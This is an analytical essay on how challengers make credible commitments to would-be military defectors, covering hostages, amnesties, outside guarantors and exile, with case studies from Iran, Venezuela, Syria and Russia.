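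Some fighters avoid long-term promises. In the Yemeni civil war that ended in 1970, the royalists had no regular army and had to bargain with tribal sheikhs before each large operation. The sheikhs therefore did not have to rely much on what the royalists would do after the war. But the royalists could not count on the sheikhs, whose loyalty Walter describes as open to the highest bidder.

### Hostages and secrets

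Schelling observes that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because others would have little reason to trust its promises. The leader in Myerson's model gains for the same reason when he gives his captains the means to depose him.

A challenger and a defector usually have no court to enforce their promises, so each may need to hold something the other values. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner can promise silence, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep the promise. He could make the promise believable by confessing to a crime of his own, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could ruin the other. Rulers once exchanged hostages for similar reasons.

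A hostage secures a promise only if the person making it would lose more by losing the hostage than he would gain by breaking his word. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* illustrates this with a Norse myth. The wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up as a test of strength, on condition that the god Tyr puts his right hand in Fenrir's mouth as a pledge that they will free him. The gods then refuse to free him, and Tyr loses his hand. They accept this loss because they want so much to keep Fenrir tied up. Wu Sangui also accepted such a loss when he rebelled in 1673 while the Qing court was holding his son.

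Until a plot succeeds, its partners have a reason to keep their promises to each other, because either can ruin the other by going to the incumbent. After the victory there is no incumbent to tell, and having plotted may even be an honour. Omichund's threat to expose the conspiracy in Bengal therefore became worthless on the day of the battle. A secret can protect a defector afterwards only if it would embarrass the winner in front of people whose support the winner still needs.

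Monika Nalepa's *Captured Commitments* (2010) found secrets of that kind in East Central Europe. In 1989 communist rulers in several countries offered the opposition free elections in return for promises of amnesty that no institution could enforce. Yet in many countries the former opposition won the elections and did not punish the old rulers.

Nalepa explains this with a model and with case studies of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The secret police had informers inside the opposition movements, and the movements' leaders did not know how many. A new government that opened the files to punish communists might therefore disgrace its own members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that punishing the old rulers would raise the governing party's public support by 10 points, while a scandal about its own informers would lower it by 40. The party will keep its promise not to punish them if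 it thinks the chance of a scandal is above one in four. Its uncertainty is enough to restrain it, so the old rulers need not reveal any names beforehand.

Events in Poland showed that the risk was real. In June 1992 the interior minister gave parliament a list of alleged informers that included President Lech Wałęsa, who had led the opposition movement Solidarity. Parliament dismissed the government within hours.

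This insurance can run out. A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo summarises Nalepa's later argument that politicians become less open to blackmail once truth commissions or laws on informers expose the secrets. A party with few informers in its ranks may also come to power and see no reason to keep the files shut. Czechoslovakia barred many former communist officials and informers from public posts in 1991, and Poland passed a milder law in 1997.

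A lone officer would find it harder to use secrets than the communist parties did. The parties had files on whole movements, and killing one official would not have made the files disappear. If an officer carries the evidence only in his head, the winner has a reason to silence him. He is safer if the winner knows that copies will be released if he is harmed. But the winner may then refuse the bargain for fear that he will demand more money later.

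### Leverage after victory

A defector has leverage if he can still hurt a winner who cheats him. He may know secrets, command troops, or have skills that the new government needs.

In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) explain why leverage of this kind protects people better than a document. By a count they cite, outgoing regimes wrote the constitution that governed 39 of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945. These constitutions often give the old elite a veto. But once the opposition controls the government, it can call the constitution illegitimate and reduce the old elite's share to the value of a coup attempt. If the share fell below that, the army would rather fight.

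Suppose a deal gives the army 50 a year. A coup would have a 40% chance of bringing it 80 and would cost 12 to attempt, so its expected value is 20. The new government can therefore cut the army's share in small steps from 50 to just over 20 without ever making a coup the better choice. If the army itself runs the businesses that produce the 50, the government cannot take the money by changing a law. It would have to use force, and it may decide that gaining 30 is not worth a fight.

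Myanmar's generals had both kinds of protection. Their 2008 constitution gave the army three key ministries and a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment. Relatives and friends of top generals also ran the large companies that benefited from foreign investment. When Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election, the constitution barred her from the presidency, so her party created a new post from which she could lead the government. The army kept its ministries, companies and weapons, and it retook power in February 2021, after her party had won another landslide.

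In Fearon and Francois's model, the old elite's protection fades as its ability to stage a coup declines. The elite may still accept the transition if the decline is slow and far enough in the future, but a sudden public sign that it is about to lose this ability can provoke a coup. A defector who keeps his battalion should therefore expect to be safest soon after the victory, before the new government has trained its own officers.

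Most officers cannot keep a battalion, but belonging to a large group may protect them. The public policy researcher José Ramón Morales Arilla argues in *The Time has Come for Credible Off-Ramps In Venezuela* (Caracas Chronicles, November 2025) that a broad amnesty can enforce itself, because a government that foresees the consequences of breaking it will keep its word. A new Venezuelan government would need many of the old regime's officers to command forces and many of its officials to run ministries. If it prosecuted one of them for corruption that the amnesty covered, others with a similar past would see that they might be next. They could withhold information, obstruct orders and stop cooperating, and eventually the security forces might overthrow the government.

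Suppose the government would gain five times as much from prosecuting one hated official as it gains from the cooperation of each of 1,000 other officials. It will leave him alone if it expects more than five of the others to stop cooperating in protest.

Morales Arilla does not think this can protect people who ordered killings or ran torture centres. Their crimes set them apart, so a corrupt customs officer would not conclude from their trial that he will be next, and nobody withdraws. International law also bars amnesty for such crimes, and a new government would face heavy pressure at home and abroad to prosecute. He concludes that the only offer they could believe is safe passage to a country out of reach of international courts. *How Venezuela Actually Becomes a Democracy* (Morales-Arilla, 2025) adds that the opposition cannot guarantee such an exile, so foreign governments would have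 to.

The argument for the larger group is plausible but depends on how the winner cheats. Fearon and Francois point out that a winner can renege on only part of a promise. A government could retire some officers early, trim the pensions of others and describe each prosecution as an exception, and the rest might never agree on when to resist. The argument also requires the winner to understand how much it needs the people it is about to betray. The Iraqi officers who joined the insurgency made the Americans suffer for a broken promise, but only after the Americans had abolished their army.

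A broad amnesty can also weaken an officer's reason to change sides. In the worked example, a loyalist of the defeated side ends up with −60 and a cheated defector with −50. If an amnesty protects everyone, both figures might rise to 0. The officer would then need odds of 0.83 instead of 0.74 to change sides, since he could serve the incumbent to the end without fearing the winner. If the amnesty protects only those who help, so that a loyalist still gets −60, the odds the officer needs fall to 0.69.

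Morales-Arilla makes amnesty conditional on officers helping the transition and not hindering it. But any condition shrinks the group that will defend the amnesty and lets the winner dispute afterwards who helped. An amnesty for all is probably better suited to persuading a whole army to stand aside than to winning over a single colonel.

### Outside guarantors

A guarantor is a third party able and willing to punish the challenger for breaking its promise. Walter argues that civil wars rarely end in negotiated settlements because each side must disarm, which leaves it unable to enforce the terms or survive an attack. An officer who hands over his unit is in the same position.

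Walter examined 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990.

| | Successful settlement | Decisive victory |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside power guaranteed the terms** | 6 | 0 |
| **No outside guarantee** | 2 | 33 |

The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where neither side had an organised partisan army to disband. The pattern rests on only six cases, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold. The settlements Walter counts as successful also include Lebanon in 1976 and Sudan in 1972, though both countries later went back to war.

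Walter argues that a credible guarantor needs its own interest in upholding the agreement, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a visible way to show resolve, such as troops at the places where fighters hand in their weapons. In Zimbabwe, Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until the new government was in place. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements, called their presence in the assembly areas "really vital". He had said earlier that he would rather control the army and let his opponents have every seat in parliament than the reverse.

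A weak guarantee may be enough if the parties keep leverage of their own. In Sudan in 1972, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia gave the southern rebels little more than his personal word that they would be safe, but the agreement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and half the positions in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the political terms were limited, but the United States stationed 14,000 troops there. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, concludes that the parties need both security guarantees while they disarm and a guaranteed share of power in the first post-war government.

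A guarantor can lose interest. In Laos and Vietnam in the 1970s, outside forces left after the settlement, often by a date they had announced, and fighting soon resumed. A guarantor can also make a deal with the side it is supposed to restrain. Schelling describes a buyer who wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. This would be harder if the buyer had bet with many people, since the seller would have to find and pay them all.

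Russia's role in southern Syria shows what can happen when a guarantor is close to one side, in this case the government, which was seeking defectors. In the summer of 2018, as Syrian forces backed by Russia retook Daraa province, Russia brokered a settlement with the rebels there. The rebels surrendered border crossings and their heavy and medium weapons. *Is Russia Reneging on its Reconciliation Agreements in Syria?* (Al-Hajj, 2021) reports that in return the government was to release detainees, clear the names of wanted men and give draft evaders and deserters six months free from prosecution. Russian officers assured residents that Russian military police would keep the government's security branches out of their areas.

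The rebels had thus given up most of their leverage before the government had done its part. Al-Hajj reports that three years later the government had not released the people it had detained earlier in the war, and that residents felt betrayed. Al-Rish, in *Why the Daraa reconciliation agreement cannot build peace*, writes that Russia did nothing when the government arrested former opposition leaders whom the settlement covered. In 2021 government forces besieged a district of Daraa city. Russia stopped the offensive by extracting concessions from the local leaders, and 70 former fighters had to leave with their families. After invading Ukraine, Russia turned its attention elsewhere, and its officers told local negotiators that it was no longer the guarantor.

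Russia met two of Walter's conditions, since it had overwhelming force and men on the ground. It wanted quiet on Syria's borders with Israel and Jordan, but it had fought to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power and had little reason to punish him for the sake of people who had tried to overthrow him.

One group of rebels, led by Ahmad al-Awda, had kept its weapons. Russia had turned the group into the Eighth Brigade, a Russian-sponsored unit of the Syrian army. Al-Hajj thinks this left al-Awda strong enough to limit the government's authority in the area. When rebels from the north attacked in late 2024, the brigade changed sides again. The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, reports that the brigade reached Damascus before the northern rebels did.

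Al-Awda then refused to hand over his weapons to the new army, according to L'Orient Today's *The Eighth Brigade*. In April 2025, after someone tried to assassinate a defence ministry official, government forces moved into the area. The brigade announced that it was dissolving, and the government confiscated its heavy weapons. Roj's *Fate of Syria’s Eighth Brigade Commander Al-Awda Remains Unclear After Group’s Dissolution* reported speculation about what had happened to him. His armed men had protected him for more than six years from a government he had reason to distrust, but four months after he helped bring it down, they had made him a rival to its successor.

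### Amnesty, exile and foreign courts

Daniels (2020), in *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination*, counted 269 amnesties that governments granted during conflicts between 1975 and 2011. Daniels found that an amnesty's strongest effect was to reduce commitment problems, rather than to provide an incentive. This is probably because fighters who still have their weapons can watch how the government treats the first people to accept.

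Algeria's government passed an amnesty law in 1999, during a civil war with Islamist rebels, and about 1,500 fighters reportedly accepted. When the law's six months ran out, the president issued a wider amnesty that covered even the worst crimes, and another 2,000 to 4,000 came forward. This second group may have been persuaded by seeing that the first was safe, or by the better terms. The army then wore down the remaining rebels, and by 2002 their group had effectively disappeared. Daniels finds more generally that a wartime amnesty can help a government gain a military advantage as well as lead to a settlement. Those who refuse it may therefore have to fight on with fewer comrades.

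An amnesty as wide as Algeria's second one is unusual. Of 297 amnesty laws between 1945 and 2010 that aimed to end civil wars, only 77 (26%) explicitly protected people who had committed serious human rights violations, according to an analysis on the website of FriEnt, a German peacebuilding network. The ICRC's *Amnesties and IHL* explains that, under the law of war, governments should try to grant the broadest possible amnesty when a civil war ends, but not to people suspected of war crimes. An officer can therefore hope for a lawful amnesty for mutiny or desertion, but not for a massacre.

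Even a sincere amnesty does not bind other countries. Caracas Chronicles' *Guaidó's Amnesty Offer* (2019) warned Venezuelan officers that a pardon at home would not protect them from prosecution abroad. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, although he had an amnesty that his own government had issued.

Exile used to be more dependable. Idi Amin, whose rule in Uganda may have killed 300,000 people, lived in Saudi Arabia until he died in 2003. The Saudis paid him monthly as long as he stayed out of politics, so either side could abandon the deal if the other broke it. That year Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia for asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria later handed him over to an international court, which sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013), in *What shall we do with the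 bad dictator?*, mention a rumour that Nigeria got debt relief in exchange. They note that such betrayals have been rare and that rulers have kept accepting offers of exile.

The risk of prosecution can make even an imperfect promise of amnesty at home more attractive than exile. *Crumbling Safe Havens* (2026) argues that courts have made foreign refuges unsafe for rebel leaders, giving them more reason to accept an amnesty and go home. In its statistical analysis, rebel groups that operated across borders and faced more scrutiny from the International Criminal Court (ICC) were more likely to obtain amnesties for serious crimes.

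Larcom and colleagues model a more troubling effect, in which firmer threats of prosecution discourage some dictators from committing atrocities but lead others to commit more of them to force an amnesty. Foreign governments lose credibility if they threaten a dictator with trial and then let him go, but the loss is limited, so they will accept it to be rid of him if his atrocities become terrible enough. An ordinary colonel could hardly use this strategy, since no foreign government would drop its threat of prosecution just to remove him.

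Prosecution may deter killings as well as give victims the justice they deserve. In *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action*, Alleyne and Morales-Arilla (2026) studied killings by Venezuelan security forces before and after six countries asked the ICC to investigate in September 2018. Killings by nationally commanded forces fell by about 32%, or 11 a week, while killings by local forces, which were less exposed to the court, showed no significant change. In December 2020 the court's prosecutor found that crimes against humanity had probably taken place, but killings did not fall afterward. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla suggest that the threat worked while people could still avoid prosecution by holding back, but that by 2020 the leaders had come to see staying in power as their only protection.

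This evidence comes from two dates in one country, and other events in 2018 might have contributed to the fall. If the explanation is right, the prospect of a trial gives officers a reason to leave before they are ordered to kill, but gives those who have already obeyed such an order a reason to keep fighting.

Impunity may also harm people who have no part in the bargain. Alvarez argues in *Pacifying Elites, Endangering Communities* that it can bring peace among elites while increasing violence in local communities. A challenger that promises to shield a torturer may therefore put other people at risk, and foreign courts may prevent it from keeping the promise.

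Most of these arrangements protect a defector better than they assure him of a reward, and few help him much in judging who will win.

| Mechanism | Assurance it supplies | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Reward; it also shows that the challenger has money | The officer keeps it and does nothing |
| Safe exit in advance | Protection, even if the challenger loses | The officer leaves without helping |
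| Payment in instalments | Reward | The act has no smaller parts, or the incumbent discovers the exchanges |
| Hostages or damaging secrets | Protection, and sometimes reward | The winner gains more by cheating, or the secret comes out |
| A unit or skill the winner needs | Protection and reward; a large unit also makes victory likelier | The winner finds a replacement or comes to fear the defector |
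| Broad amnesty | Protection from the winner's courts | The winner picks people off gradually, or the crime is too grave |
| Outside guarantor | Protection, and victory if it will also fight | It leaves, or sides with the party it should restrain |
| Exile | Protection | The host country gives him up |

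## What has happened when offers came from a distance?

The guarantors Barbara Walter described stationed soldiers where fighters handed in their weapons, and the captains in Myerson's account could meet their leader and compare how he treated them. An officer who receives an offer by telephone, on television or through a website has neither reassurance. In recent years, challengers have made many such offers to officers in Iran, Venezuela and Russia, and most of these offers failed. The clearest success involved a pilot, who could deliver what the challenger wanted and escape in the same flight.

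### Twelve hours to leave

On 13 June 2025, hours after Israel began bombing Iran, Persian-speaking Israeli operatives started calling senior Iranian officials on their mobile phones to warn them. In *Israeli warning call to top Iranian general*, Strobel, Mekhennet and Torbati cite one person familiar with the operation, who estimated that the callers reached more than 20 people. Others received the warning in a letter under the door or through their wives.

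In one recorded call, an operative told a general in the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's political system, that he had 12 hours to escape with his wife and child or he would be on Israel's list. The operative also told him to record a video renouncing the government and send it to an account on Telegram, a messaging app. The general asked how to send it. It is unclear whether he did, and one person familiar with the operation believed he was still alive and in Iran.

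The operative offered to spare the general's life, but Strobel and colleagues report no promise of money, refuge or a post under a new government. The video would have left the general less protected, because Israel could have ruined him by releasing it and he would have had no similar hold over Israel. The operative could offer evidence of Israel's power, since it had just killed the Guards' commander and the armed forces' chief of staff. But he also listed Ali Shamkhani, a former security chief, among the dead, and Shamkhani had survived. Once the general learned this, he had reason to doubt the operative's honesty or his information.

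Western security officials saw no sign of defections among high-ranking officers. The callers may not have expected any, since one source said the main aim was to deter and confuse the leadership. An Israeli official said the more serious candidates were refusing to replace the dead commanders. If so, the threats frightened people out of taking promotions, which is much easier than persuading them to change sides.

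### Immunity with nowhere to claim it

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, President Trump spoke directly to the Guards, the armed forces and the police. He told them to lay down their weapons and have complete immunity (CTV News, *Read US President Trump's statement on Iran in full*) or face "certain death" (Hutchinson, *Trump threatens 'certain death' to Iranian guard who don't 'lay down' weapons*, 2026). He repeated the choice the next day (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Announces an Iran Attack Update*, 2026). On 5 March he added that Iranian forces would have a chance to take back their country (UNN, *Trump offered Iranian security forces a choice between "immunity" and guaranteed death*, 2026).

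Trump was promising protection, and the bombing was supposed to convince officers that the challenger would win. But Trump published no procedure for accepting the offer. In Iraq in 2003, American troops arrived soon after the messages urging soldiers to go home. A colonel in Isfahan, by contrast, had no American to surrender to and no way to register that he had stopped fighting. An aircrew bombing his barracks could not have known that he had stopped, so he might well have died whichever choice he made, and the threat gave him little reason to comply.

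The promise also left open who would grant the immunity. An American president can influence prosecutions in the United States, but he cannot bind an Iranian court or a future Iranian government. It was also unclear where a defector could live. Zee News' *Trump urged Iran’s elite IRGC to surrender; hours later, missiles began flying* notes that the United States designated the Guards a terrorist organisation in 2019 and the European Union did the same in early 2026. Canada has barred senior Iranian officials since 2022. Iran War Dispatches reports that 26 of them have turned up there anyway and that Canada has deported only one, but a general could hardly rely on lax enforcement when planning his family's future.

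On 14 June Trump announced a memorandum of understanding with Iran in which the United States agreed to respect Iran's sovereignty and stay out of its internal affairs, according to Ya Libnan's *Regime change?* (2026), a Reuters special report. An officer who had laid down his arms in March would by then have been living under the government he had deserted, and the United States, which had promised him immunity, had just agreed not to interfere. The Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause* describes a similar sense of abandonment among ordinary Iranians.

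Betting odds give a rough idea of how *p*, the challenger's chance of winning, changed. On the first day of the war, gamblers on the prediction site Polymarket put the chance that the regime would collapse by the end of 2027 at 55%. By 8 June they put it at 13% (Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026)). The officer in the worked example needed 74% if he thought the challenger as likely to cheat as to pay. A safe way out would have lowered that to 51%. A death threat that he believed applied only to those who stayed loyal would have lowered it to 52%, if the loyalist's payoff is set at −200. On these invented payoffs, an offer with a safe way out might have persuaded him to defect in the first days of the war, but not by June. The gamblers were mostly outsiders, though, and an officer inside the Guards may never have thought the chance of collapse was as high as they did.

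### A register nobody can inspect

Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the shah overthrown in the 1979 revolution, did give officers a way to reply. In June 2025 he announced a secure channel for members of the armed forces, the police and the government. They were to scan a code shown during a television broadcast, and he warned them not to trust any other code on social media. Iran International's *Exiled prince opens secure channel for Iranian security forces to defect* (2025) quotes him as saying that hundreds had already joined.

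The number he claimed grew to nearly 20,000 within weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post, and to at least 50,000 by late July, though his team was still checking who they were (Iran International's *Exiled prince says 50,000 insiders back Iran regime change* (2025)). Early in 2026 he said that "large sections" of the army and security forces had whispered their loyalty to him, as DW reported. In February he spoke of more than 160,000 applicants, many of them from military, security and state institutions.

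The Guards have about 190,000 active personnel. If even a quarter of the 160,000 had been serving Guards, they would have made up a fifth of the force, and at least some units would probably have wavered when the war began later that month. In July 2026 Pahlavi claimed much less. He said that individual members of the Guards, the army and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guards, had sent him private messages, but that he was "not at all" in talks with the Guards' command (AzerNEWS's *Iran's exiled prince Reza Pahlavi says IRGC members are secretly contacting him*).

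Two academic critics dispute this story in the Washington Examiner's *Iran crown prince’s phantom army of the Revolutionary Guard defectors exposed* (2026). Because his X account accepts private messages from only 66 approved accounts, they conclude that he either invented his military support or was manipulated by Iranian intelligence. The evidence does not establish this, since he spoke of social media in general and the messages might have reached him elsewhere. But they argue convincingly that he scaled back his claims when a journalist pressed him.

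By September Pahlavi was saying that officials were quietly withholding cooperation while keeping their posts. The Levant Files' *Pahlavi’s “Quiet Defections” Claim Looks More Like Psychological Warfare Than News* (2026) accepts that this is possible but objects that he gave no names, units or checkable examples. If nobody defects openly, he can say that the movement is still secret. In October he launched a sign-up service on Telegram. In *Reza Pahlavi's Latest Telegram Bot*, published on a website hostile to him, Aslani (2026) asked what the earlier campaign had achieved and who was protecting the people who registered.

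Pahlavi's offer was weak on all three assurances. He had said in 2018 that uncorrupt members of the paramilitary forces should not automatically become targets after a change of regime. That was a form of protection, but only if he won. He announced no refuge and no reward. The sign-up totals were the only evidence he could give that others were ready to move, and an officer couldn't inspect the register to see whether his own commander was on it. An officer who signed up also put his name on a list that the government had reason to steal.

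### Why the Guards held together

The Guards did not split. On 22 October 2026, *How is the Iranian regime still standing?* (Ali, 2026) described the security apparatus as still largely unified, even though the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had died in the first strikes. A November commentary in Eurasia Review, *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*, adds that the leadership had replaced its dead commanders. Writers on Iran explain this unity in at least five ways.

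Some analysts emphasise belief. Kasra Aarabi and Saeid Golkar argue in Persuasion that decades of selective recruitment and indoctrination have taught Guards to see compromise as an ideological danger. They estimate that the United States and Israel have killed more than 100 senior Guards commanders, so a deal with Trump could look like a betrayal of the dead. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) describes Iran's present leaders as men formed by the war with Iraq in the 1980s, who will fight back before they give in. Nationalism may have strengthened these feelings. Asadzade reports in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (2026) that even exiled critics of the government supported the military after Trump suggested that Iran's borders might change.

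Guards also have a great deal to lose, because their salaries, housing, hospitals and businesses depend on the regime. Sanctions raise the value of the ports and smuggling routes they control, and the war made them more powerful still. In July Golkar called them "something close to the state itself" (Middle East Forum's *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner*). In the earlier rule, L is the value of having stayed loyal to an incumbent who survives. It rose while Trump was asking them to give it up. It may be falling again, since Ali reports concern about whether the government can keep paying its soldiers and police.

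Iran also keeps its security officers under surveillance. A former special forces commander who defected, identified only as Omid, told Deutsche Welle that the authorities confiscate their passports, restrict their travel and vet the people they want to marry. Many live in closed compounds with their own schools and mosques (UA.News' *Defectors allege secret circle of Iranian security officials*).

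Officers may simply have doubted that the regime would fall. Mahroug (2026), in *Iran*, finds that the regime had prepared for the killing of its leaders by decentralising its structures. An officer who still received orders the morning after Khamenei's death had good evidence that the regime could function without its leader.

The Guards may also have distrusted Trump's offer. It came without a procedure, and his government had attacked Iran in the middle of negotiations. The attack deepened Iranian leaders' suspicion of Washington, according to Minval Politika's *Парадокс иранской мощи*, a Russian version of an article in Foreign Affairs. Ali Ansari, a historian of Iran, points out that many of the last shah's supporters could flee to the United States and Europe, but asks of the Guards, "Where are these guys going to go?" (quoted in Hvylya's *Where are these guys going to go?*).

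The Iranian case cannot distinguish between these five explanations, because all of them predict that the Guards would stay. A believer who would have refused any terms and a frightened man who wanted to leave both stayed. Telling them apart would require comparing similar officers who received different offers, such as some with a guaranteed refuge and some without. Nobody made the Guards a public offer with a refuge and a procedure, so nobody knows how many would have accepted one.

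One piece of evidence suggests that some Iranian officials can be reached. *The war united the nation in defending Iran*, a commentary in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, admits that foreign intelligence services have infiltrated the country widely, perhaps from the lower levels to the top, but insists that the infiltrators are individuals and not a faction that could carry out a coup. Private recruitment apparently succeeded in some of the same institutions that ignored the public appeals, and an individual spy does not need to believe that the regime will fall.

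The Guards may also divide later. *The Islamic Republic is preparing for civil war to cling to power*, an opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle, argues that feuds over money and power within the elite could lead to defections, especially if protests return around the anniversary of the January 2026 killings.

### Venezuela's offers

Venezuela's opposition was closer to the officers it wanted to win over, but for years it had votes and foreign support without control of the state. In 2016 it used its majority in the National Assembly to pass an amnesty law. Morales Arilla, in Caracas Chronicles, says the law was designed to encourage defections and that officials ignored it. The supreme court, which sided with President Nicolás Maduro, struck it down within two weeks, so the Assembly could not have kept its promise even if every legislator had been sincere.

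In 2019 Juan Guaidó, whom the United States and dozens of other countries recognised as interim president, offered another amnesty. His supporters handed copies to soldiers in the street, and some soldiers burned them. Morales Arilla doubts that better terms would have helped, because insiders preferred the power they had to anything the opposition could credibly offer, and saw little risk of losing it. His argument that a broad amnesty can enforce itself is about whether a winner would keep its word, but in 2019 most officers did not expect the opposition to win.

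Some soldiers did respond. On 23 February 2019 Guaidó tried to bring aid trucks across the border from Colombia, and soldiers began to desert over the bridges. More than a thousand crossed within a few months, many with their families. Being in Colombia gave them some protection from Maduro, but they had expected to return soon as part of a new army. By May hotels in the border city of Cúcuta were threatening to evict them over unpaid bills. The press then reported allegations that two of Guaidó's representatives had misused money meant for the soldiers, and Guaidó asked for an investigation. A year later some of the deserters joined a small seaborne raid on Venezuela, in which Maduro's forces killed several men and captured dozens.

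General Manuel Cristopher Figuera, who headed the intelligence service, fared better. On 30 April 2019 he backed Guaidó's attempt to win over the military, and when it failed he fled to Colombia and later to the United States. Washington had sanctioned him in February and lifted the sanctions on 7 May. Vice President Mike Pence announced the decision in a speech and said that others who followed Figuera's example could expect the same.

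The United States could deliver this reward alone, without waiting for Guaidó to win. The reward was quick and public, required little of the United States, and showed other sanctioned officials what they would receive. But it only returned Figuera to where he had stood before February, and he had lost his career and his country. Few senior officers followed. A private who compared the general's treatment with the hotel bills in Cúcuta would also have learned that foreign governments look after defectors when other generals are watching how they are treated.

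Distant challengers can also endanger the people they are courting. During the April 2019 attempt, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, publicly named three top officials, including the defence minister, and said they had promised to abandon Maduro. If they had been wavering, they now had to prove their loyalty. Bitner Villegas, Maduro's pilot, faced the same problem in 2025 when a former US official posted his photograph. Neither American bore any of the risk. A plotter inside the country would probably have been more careful, because if his contacts were arrested, he might be too.

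The agent offered to make Villegas rich but did not guarantee that he or his family would survive the attempt, and retired while still waiting for an answer. When US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 without the pilot's help, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had saved the $50 million reward.

Insiders seem to have played some part. American news organisations reported after the raid that the CIA had a source in the government who helped it follow Maduro's movements. Reuters reported that US officials had been in contact with the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, for months. According to The Guardian, Vice President Delcy Rodríguez and her brother had let Washington know they would cooperate once Maduro was gone, though they did not agree to help remove him. These accounts rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to make Maduro's circle distrust one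 another.

If the reports are right, the people at the top chose the option that required the least trust. Rodríguez became acting president, and the United States worked with her because it needed someone who could run the country. She did not have to rely on a promised reward, because she already held the office from which she would benefit. The CIA's source took a far greater risk, and the public doesn't know what the agency promised that person or whether it has paid.

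### Pilots

A pilot who flies to the other side needs to believe only that it will survive, pay him and keep him safe, not that it will win the war. This removes much of the doubt about *p* that made the offers to the Guards fail.

In April 1953, near the end of the Korean War, the United Nations command dropped leaflets that promised $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 jet. No Kum-sok, a North Korean, landed one near Seoul that September. He received the money, but he had not heard of the offer before he defected. He had wanted to leave for years and took his chance when the fighting stopped. His case shows that a defection can follow a distant offer without being caused by it.

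Ukraine made similar offers after Russia's invasion in 2022. A law passed that April set rewards for Russians who surrendered equipment, including $1 million for a warplane and $500,000 for a helicopter. A reward set by law is easier to believe than a sum a recruiter offers privately, because a government that refused to pay would be publicly breaking its own law while it still wanted more aircraft.

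Maksym Kuzminov, a Russian helicopter pilot, contacted Ukraine's military intelligence agency himself. The agency helped get his family out of Russia before he acted. In August 2023 he flew his Mi-8 across the border at very low altitude. The two other men on board, who did not know his plan, died after the landing. Ukraine paid him $500,000 and presented him at a press conference, where he urged other pilots to follow him.

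So he had received the promised reward, and the people Russia could most easily have punished had been protected in advance. But a reward can be paid once, while a defector needs protection for life. Men presented as military intelligence officers said on Russian state television that he would not live to stand trial. He moved to Spain under a false name, and in February 2024 gunmen shot him in the garage of an apartment building in Villajoyosa. Spanish and Ukrainian officials suspected Russia. Its foreign intelligence chief called him a "moral corpse" but did not admit any role.

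Ukrainian officials said Kuzminov had been free to stay in Ukraine, where they could have guarded him. He had reportedly contacted a former girlfriend in Russia. He may have made himself easier to find, but a challenger who promises safety has to expect defectors to get lonely, as the CIA learned from Vitaly Yurchenko. Other Russian pilots could see that Ukraine had kept its word, but also that Kuzminov was dead within six months.

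### Tests and impostors

All these officers also had to decide whether an offer was real. It might have come from the challenger, from a fraudster, or from the officer's own security service to test his loyalty. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police invented a challenger. Under Operation Trust, they ran a false monarchist organisation that claimed to have members throughout the Soviet state and army. Its envoys travelled to Western Europe, won over Russian exiles and persuaded them to postpone their own attacks while the organisation supposedly prepared its coup.

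In 1925 the Trust, a fake anti-Bolshevik organisation run entirely by the Soviet secret police, invited Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, to cross the border from Finland and meet its leaders. He was shot in Moscow that November. The Trust also took Vasily Shulgin, a well-known exile, on a secret tour of Soviet cities, and he later published an enthusiastic book about what he had seen. Shulgin had met members, attended meetings and returned safely, which would satisfy most people that an organisation was genuine. The deception lasted until 1927, when one of the men running it fled to Finland and exposed it. Until then, a Soviet officer who wanted to overthrow the Bolsheviks might have joined the Trust without knowing that the police controlled it.

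To see how much such doubt matters, suppose that the officer in the worked example might also receive a false offer, and that he loses the same 200 by answering one as he does in a failed defection. The table shows how sure he must be that an offer is real before he does better by accepting it.

| Chance that the challenger wins | He trusts it completely | He thinks it as likely to cheat as to pay |
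|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 56% | 74% |
| **75%** | 73% | 98% |

If the challenger sends ten real offers, the incumbent can keep even the most favourable of these officers silent by sending nine false ones. Four false offers are enough for an officer who gives the challenger a 90% chance of winning but only half trusts it. The incumbent doesn't have to send any if officers believe it does. False offers also cost it very little, since it never has to pay anybody.

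Tests do further damage if officers must report any approach. An officer who ignores a false offer fails the test, just as he would by accepting it, so the safest choice is to report every offer, even one he might have liked to take. The challenger then loses its contacts as well as the officer.

The challenger can fall into the same trap. In 2022 Ukrainian operatives tried to persuade Russian pilots to hand over their aircraft, and the FSB, Russia's security service, said it had followed the talks. Ukrainian prosecutors later accused Roman Chervinsky, an officer involved, of giving away information that helped Russia bomb an airfield where a pilot was supposed to land. The attack killed the airfield's commander. Chervinsky denies wrongdoing and says he acted with approval. A challenger that has been caught this way will demand more proof from the next pilot, who may be sincere but unable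 to provide it safely.

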